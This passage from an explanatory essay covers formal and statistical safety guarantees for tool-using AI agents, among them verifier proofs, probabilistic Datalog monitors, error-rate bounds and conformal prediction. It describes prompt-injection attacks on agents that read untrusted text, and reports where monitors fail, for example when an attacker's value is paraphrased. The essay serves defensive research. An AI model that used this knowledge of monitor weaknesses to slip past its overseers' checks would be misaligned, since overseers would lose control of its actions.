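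The firm can close this gap by requiring a trusted source for the payee. Costa and colleagues suggest the same for messages, where the recipient must come from trusted data but the text need not. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) goes further and allows a sensitive value only if the user's request authorises it and it comes from a suitable kind of source. This also covers mistakes that involve no attacker, such as putting a genuine account number in the wrong payment. But the system still has to trust a program to work out correctly what the user's request authorises.

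With the payee taken from the register and the limit typed in by an employee, the verifier can prove that

for every amount r that the parser might return, the agent pays r to Harlow's registered account if r ≤ 5,000, and otherwise pays nothing.

A proof that covers every amount, including one that an attacker dictates to the quarantined model, is the best reply proponents of guaranteed-safe AI have to the argument that reading is a perception problem. With such a proof, nobody has to define correct reading. The agent can also still pay invoices, which it couldn't do if it had to allow for every possible approval note.

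The reply works for an agent that reads ordinary prose from strangers, so it is more general than a list of permitted DNA sequences. It is also realistic about attackers, because it doesn't depend on a model recognising a hostile document. Critics would have to dispute its assumptions about labels, the register and the user's request, which a firm can control much better than what arrives in its inbox.

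However, the proof doesn't restrict the amount, which is set by whoever wrote the invoice. If Harlow did 4,200 pounds' worth of work and bills for 4,900, the parser reads the invoice correctly, the money goes to the right account, and the firm loses 700 pounds. Labelling the amount as untrusted wouldn't help unless the firm had another source for it. If the policy required a trusted amount, the agent couldn't pay from the invoice, and somebody at the firm would have to confirm the figure by checking the work.

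## Adding reading errors to the safety bound

Having staff confirm every figure is slow, so the firm might accept a small chance of error if it knew how small the chance was. Guaranteed-safe AI allows this, because Dalrymple and colleagues count an upper bound on the probability of harm as a guarantee.

Suppose for now that the documents are true. Let M be the event that the agent misreads something the rule depends on, and H the event that its action breaks the rule. Then

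P(H) = P(H and M) + P(H and not M) ≤ P(M) + P(H | not M).

If the verifier is sound and the rest of the world model is right, the last term is zero, so the chance of breaking the rule is at most the chance of a misreading. By the union bound, the chance of misreading at least one field is at most the sum of the error rates for each field. If the parser gets *approved* wrong 2% of the time and *amount* wrong 1% of the time, it gets at least one of them wrong at most 3% of the time. *Payee* adds nothing to the sum because it comes from the supplier register, and an approval button would remove the 2%.

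People can use this bound without a formal definition of correct reading, as long as they can recognise correct readings in a sample to measure the error rate.

### Fifty documents

Now suppose a task requires the agent to read 50 documents, and it misreads each with probability 2%. The union bound gives 50 × 0.02 = 100%, which says nothing. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

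1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

If they always occur together, it is only 2%. The individual error rates don't determine where in this range the truth lies.

However, a misreading doesn't always cause harm, and the average number of misread documents is one in all of these cases. If each misread invoice costs the firm at most 5,000 pounds, the expected loss is at most 50 × 0.02 × 5,000 = 5,000 pounds, whether or not the errors are independent. A firm can budget for that loss, but the same calculation is much less reassuring when the harm is a leaked medical record.

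It would be risky to assume that language models' errors are independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. These results compare different models on the same question, but one model reading fifty invoices with the same layout seems at least as likely to repeat a mistake.

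Dependence between risks hardly matters when there are only a few and each is small. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose checking an agent's plan, its surroundings and its execution separately, then combining the three guarantees. If each holds with probability 99%, the union bound gives a probability of at least 97% that all three hold, while independence would give 97.03%. The difficulty comes from adding up many risks. Bensalem and colleagues also list as an open problem how to estimate the separate probabilities from runs that aren't independent.

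### The worst case for a leaked file

A monitor can often get a tighter bound by tracing how each error would lead to harm. There is little work on this for language-model agents. Dantas and colleagues surveyed 38 studies and found only one on probabilistic safety. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind and two universities, presents a method for policies written in Datalog, a language of if-then rules that derive new facts from known ones.

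In their example, an agent redacts a file called a.txt, joins the result to b.txt, and sends the combined file to an outside vendor. A detector gives a.txt a 0.9 probability of containing sensitive data and b.txt a 0.2 probability. The redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. Sensitive data leaks if

(a.txt is sensitive ∧ redaction fails) ∨ b.txt is sensitive.

These three probabilities are compatible with many patterns of dependence. Here is one of the worst, for 100 runs:

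| Runs | a.txt sensitive | Redaction fails | b.txt sensitive | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 20 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 60 | yes | no | no | no |
| 10 | no | no | no | no |

The leak probability is 0.300. No other pattern can exceed it, because redaction fails in only 10 runs and b.txt is sensitive in only 20. If the three facts were independent, the first part of the formula would have probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the leak probability would be

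0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272.

A monitor that blocks actions with a leak probability of 30% or more would therefore stop the agent from sending the file under the worst-case calculation but allow it under the other.

The difference can be much larger. If the agent runs the same redaction tool twice on a file, assuming the runs fail independently gives a failure probability of 0.1² = 1%. But a tool that misses a name once will probably miss it again, so the real probability could still be 10%.

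### Why early yes-or-no decisions lose information

An ordinary monitor needs definite facts, so developers often turn each probability into a yes or no before applying the rule. Solko-Breslin and colleagues give an example in which an agent tries to send an outside service text based on two messages. A classifier estimates a 0.45 probability that the first message refers to a protected company and a 0.25 probability that the second does. With a threshold of 0.5, both become "no" and the monitor allows the action.

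The probability that at least one message refers to the company is 0.59 if the two cases are independent, and could be as high as 0.70. A monitor that kept the probabilities and applied the limit of 0.5 at the end would block the action. That might be a mistake, because the combined probability is 0.45 if the less likely reference occurs only when the more likely one does. But a monitor that applies a threshold to each message separately can't detect that the risk may be above the limit.

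### An exact calculation and a cheaper one

To find the worst case in general, Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a linear program, which finds the largest value of a sum subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are the probabilities of each combination of true and false facts. Combinations that contradict the rules get probability zero, the rest must add up to one, and together they must match the known probability of each input. If the monitor knows only a range for an input, the program uses the range. The program then finds the highest probability of a violation that these constraints allow.

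The program grows too quickly to use on long runs. The file example has three input facts and three derived ones, which makes 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and thirty facts would make more than a billion.

The cheaper version keeps only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts being true together. For thirty facts that means 496 numbers, counting one fixed at 1. This is enough to express the rules because any Datalog derivation can be split into steps that depend on at most two earlier facts. For a step "u or w", for example,

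P(u or w) = P(u) + P(w) − P(u and w).

The method requires the matrix formed by these numbers to be positive semidefinite, as it is for any real probability distribution. The problem is then a semidefinite program, which standard solvers can handle in polynomial time.

Let R* be the exact worst case and R*_SDP the result of the cheaper calculation. The soundness theorem states that

R* ≤ R*_SDP.

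Every distribution allowed in the exact calculation produces a matrix allowed in the faster one, with the same probability of a violation. The faster calculation therefore covers every real possibility and perhaps some impossible ones, so its maximum can't be lower than the exact one. A monitor that uses the faster calculation may block too much, but it never allows an action that the exact calculation would have blocked.

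### What the experiments measured

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the method on 197 sequences of shell commands from the Intercode benchmark and 377 agent runs from the ATBench benchmark. They compared it with a simulation that assumes independence, a monitor with separate thresholds, and Praline, an earlier system from *Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (2025). The table shows the results when the monitor's limit was a violation probability of 0.5.

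| Method | Violations blocked: Intercode, ATBench | Blocks that were justified: Intercode, ATBench |
|---|---|---|
| semidefinite program | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Praline | 100%, 100% | 97.9%, 100% |
| simulation assuming independence | 70.2%, 91.9% | 100%, 100% |
| separate thresholds | 70.2%, 95.0% | 100%, 100% |

The new method was also faster than Praline on these tasks, averaging 0.2 to 0.3 seconds instead of 1 to 7. It was slower on a set of problems about leaks in cryptographic software, taking 1.9 seconds compared with Praline's 0.3.

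The perfect scores are limited evidence of safety. A "violation" here is an action whose exact worst-case probability exceeds the limit, so the test measures how closely the faster calculation matches the exact one, not how many files would really have leaked. The researchers also generated the detector and redaction probabilities at random, and left out runs with more than 12 input facts and rules because the exact calculation was too slow on those runs.

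For the same reason, it remains largely unknown how many safe actions the new method blocks. The paper defines utility as the share of blocks that were justified, which was never below 98% for the new method. But blocking an action with a real leak probability of 5% and a worst case of 60% counts as justified, and a user would probably disagree with that.

Knowing something about the dependence can reduce the number of unjustified blocks. If a user says that files in the same folder tend to be sensitive together, their risks overlap more, so the chance that at least one is sensitive is lower than if the files were independent. In a version of the Intercode test with such information about all the input files, and a limit of 0.2, 98.2% of the new method's blocks were justified. The simulation couldn't use the information and overestimated the risk, so only 60.6% of its blocks were justified.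 Assuming independence can therefore make a monitor too strict as well as too lenient.

The worst-case bound can still rise to 1 over a long run as an agent merges more uncertain inputs, even when each input has a small error rate, as it did for the 50 documents. Solko-Breslin and colleagues regard this as unavoidable when nobody knows how the errors depend on each other. They suggest asking the user when the calculation becomes too slow, but warn that this could lead to approval fatigue.

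### Where the error rates come from

The method needs an error rate for each tool. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest testing the tool on labelled examples and calculating a Clopper–Pearson limit, which turns k failures in N independent trials into an upper limit on the true rate. At 95% confidence, the limit is the rate u at which k or fewer failures would occur with a probability of only 5%. When there are no failures, this means

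(1 − u)ᴺ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

If the parser reads 300 invoices without a mistake, the firm can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that lowering this limit to 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without an error. Lowering it to one in a million would take about three million.

For a given number of trials, the limit rises with the number of failures. A table in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) shows that, at 90% confidence, the limit for 300 trials is 0.8% with no failures and 5.1% with ten.

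To keep the union bound below 1% for the 50-document task, the firm needs an error rate below 0.02% per document, and showing this takes about 15,000 trials without an error. If the firm instead tested whole tasks, 149 tasks without a misreading would bound the error rate per task at 2%, regardless of how errors within a task depend on each other. The firm would still have to label 7,450 documents.

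Confidence levels also need combining. If the bound relies on ten separately measured rates, each with 95% confidence, the union bound guarantees only 50% confidence that all ten limits hold. For 95% overall, each limit needs 99.5% confidence, which raises the number of error-free trials needed to establish a 1% limit from 299 to 528.

Nor do 300 invoices always count as 300 trials. If they come from 30 suppliers with ten invoices each, a parser that misreads one invoice from a supplier will often misread the others. Kaur uses the standard correction, which divides the number of trials by

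1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation within groups. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the 300 invoices are worth about 158, and the limit rises from 1% to 1.9%. Kaur describes this use of the correction as a rough guide. The direction is certain, though, and firms rarely have test sets without such groups.

### When new text differs from the test

These limits apply only to text like that in the test. Kaur notes that a clean test places no upper limit on the error rate in use unless something connects the test text to the text in use. If none of the firm's 300 test invoices has a supplier's stamp, and Harlow, which stamps its invoices, later sends a tenth of all invoices, a parser that misreads Harlow's stamp has an error rate of 10% despite the clean test.

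Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, use a standard result about such changes. If the average error rate was at most α on the old distribution P, then on a new distribution Q it is at most

α + TV(P, Q).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. If 5% of the firm's invoices now come from a new supplier and the rest are as before, the distance is 5% and a limit of 1% rises to 6%. The result is useful only if the firm can bound the distance, which it can't do for invoices it hasn't seen.

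Attackers are a harder case because they can choose text that the parser misreads. If a misread phrase appears in one ordinary email in a million, it barely affects the measured error rate, but an attacker who discovers it can put it in every email.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume this doesn't happen. Their attacker can plant instructions in what the agent reads, and knows the policy and the tools' failure rates, but can't affect when the tools fail. They suggest this limit could hold if the tools receive input only from trusted sources, or if developers have trained them to resist manipulation. They don't test either condition. An agent that reads email from strangers can't meet the first condition, and earlier attempts to train models to resist hostile text have a poor record. The worst-case theorem remains correct, but its inputs may be wrong by any amount.

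Rahman and colleagues used recorded agent runs to measure how an attack can change a monitor's failure rate. The monitor used a detector that flags values taken from untrusted text. The target was to let through violations in at most 2% of fields that determine where an action goes, such as the recipient or the account. With a detector threshold set on ordinary attacks, violations rose to 4.8% on average and 60% in the worst case when the attacker's value no longer appeared word for word in the text. Resetting the threshold with labelled examples of the new attack reduced violations to 0.04%, but the monitor then interfered with 84% of harmless fields.

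### Keeping a set of readings

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to make the parser return a set of values rather than one value with an error rate. The set contains the right value with a chosen probability, 1 − α.

To do this, the firm first labels n documents. For each one, it computes a score that measures how badly the correct value fits the parser's output, such as one minus the probability the parser gave it. It then sorts the scores and finds the one in position

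⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new document, the parser keeps every value whose score is no higher than this threshold. With 99 labelled notes and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If the new note is like the others, its correct value is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of being kept.

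Conformal prediction works well with a verifier. The agent pays only if the payment is acceptable under every reading in the set, so it can break the rule only when the set omits the correct reading, which happens with probability at most α. The method therefore gives a statistical way to choose which readings to keep, but it depends on examples that people must label correctly.

The guarantee is an average over documents, as *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) explains. A parser could keep the right reading for 94% of typed invoices and 54% of scans, and still reach 90% overall if one invoice in ten is a scan. Rahman and colleagues found the same problem with the fields of tool calls. About 12% of the fields determined where an action goes, so a 1% limit on errors overall would allow errors in about 8% of those fields.

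They therefore set a separate threshold for each kind of field using conformal risk control, a related method that limits the average error rate instead of returning sets. This requires enough examples of each kind, but their data contained only about 91 passwords and other credentials across six models, which supports a limit of about 3%.

Their method stopped all the attacks in their main comparison, but it blocked or changed 30.6% of harmless fields. Agents completed 35.1% of their tasks without a defence, 25.2% when the monitor could replace a suspicious value with a trusted one, and 9.9% when it had to reject the call. The agents in these recorded runs couldn't react to a block, so live agents might do better.

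Some of this cost is unavoidable. Suppose a parser is wrong on a share μ of documents, and the firm wants an error rate of at most α among those it accepts. If it accepts a share p, at most αp of all documents are accepted errors, and the rejected documents contain at most 1 − p. So μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which gives

1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

To get from 5% errors to 1%, the firm must reject at least 4% of documents, even if its confidence score identifies the errors perfectly. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses this formula to show when a target is realistic. On a JSON data-extraction task, models had an average error of 3.3% and could meet a 10% target without rejecting anything. On a set of factual questions with an average error of 80%, no method could certify even a 20% target.

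### When the examples stop being interchangeable

Conformal prediction requires exchangeability, meaning that the labelled documents and the new one are equally likely to occur in any order. New suppliers and changes inside the firm's software break this condition.

Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, kept the questions and trained models the same and changed only how the models ran. They varied the temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, and quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. They aimed for 90% of the sets to contain the right answer. On a multiple-choice test, eight small models averaged 90.2% when the settings matched those used for calibration. When the settings differed, the average fell to 63.9%, and to 50.8% for the worst choice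 of calibration settings. The effect varied widely between models and tests, and some mismatches made the sets larger than necessary.

A firm that uses a model through an online service may not know when the provider changes such settings. It could calibrate separately under several settings and use the most cautious threshold, but this protects it only against the settings it tried.

The right threshold also depends on the type of document. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) found that models were underconfident on structured drug labels and overconfident on free-text radiology reports. The same threshold might therefore be too strict for Harlow's invoices and too lenient for its emails.

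An agent's actions also create dependence between steps, because they affect what it reads next. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that applying conformal prediction separately at each step therefore gives no guarantee for the whole run. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) treats each complete run as one example, so the runs have to be exchangeable but the steps within them do not. To use this method, the firm would need hundreds of labelled runs that resemble future ones.

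Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another to test what happens when the text changes completely. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 cases, and a method that adjusts its threshold as it goes did no better. The tests were difficult because the models were wrong at least 40% of the time on the new data. A monitor that was given the correct answer for every input, including those it rejected, met the target in all 16 cases. Kotte proves that no method can guarantee the target under arbitrary change if it accepts some inputs and receives the correct answers only for those. To get that protection, the firm would need the correct reading of every invoice, including the ones the agent never paid.
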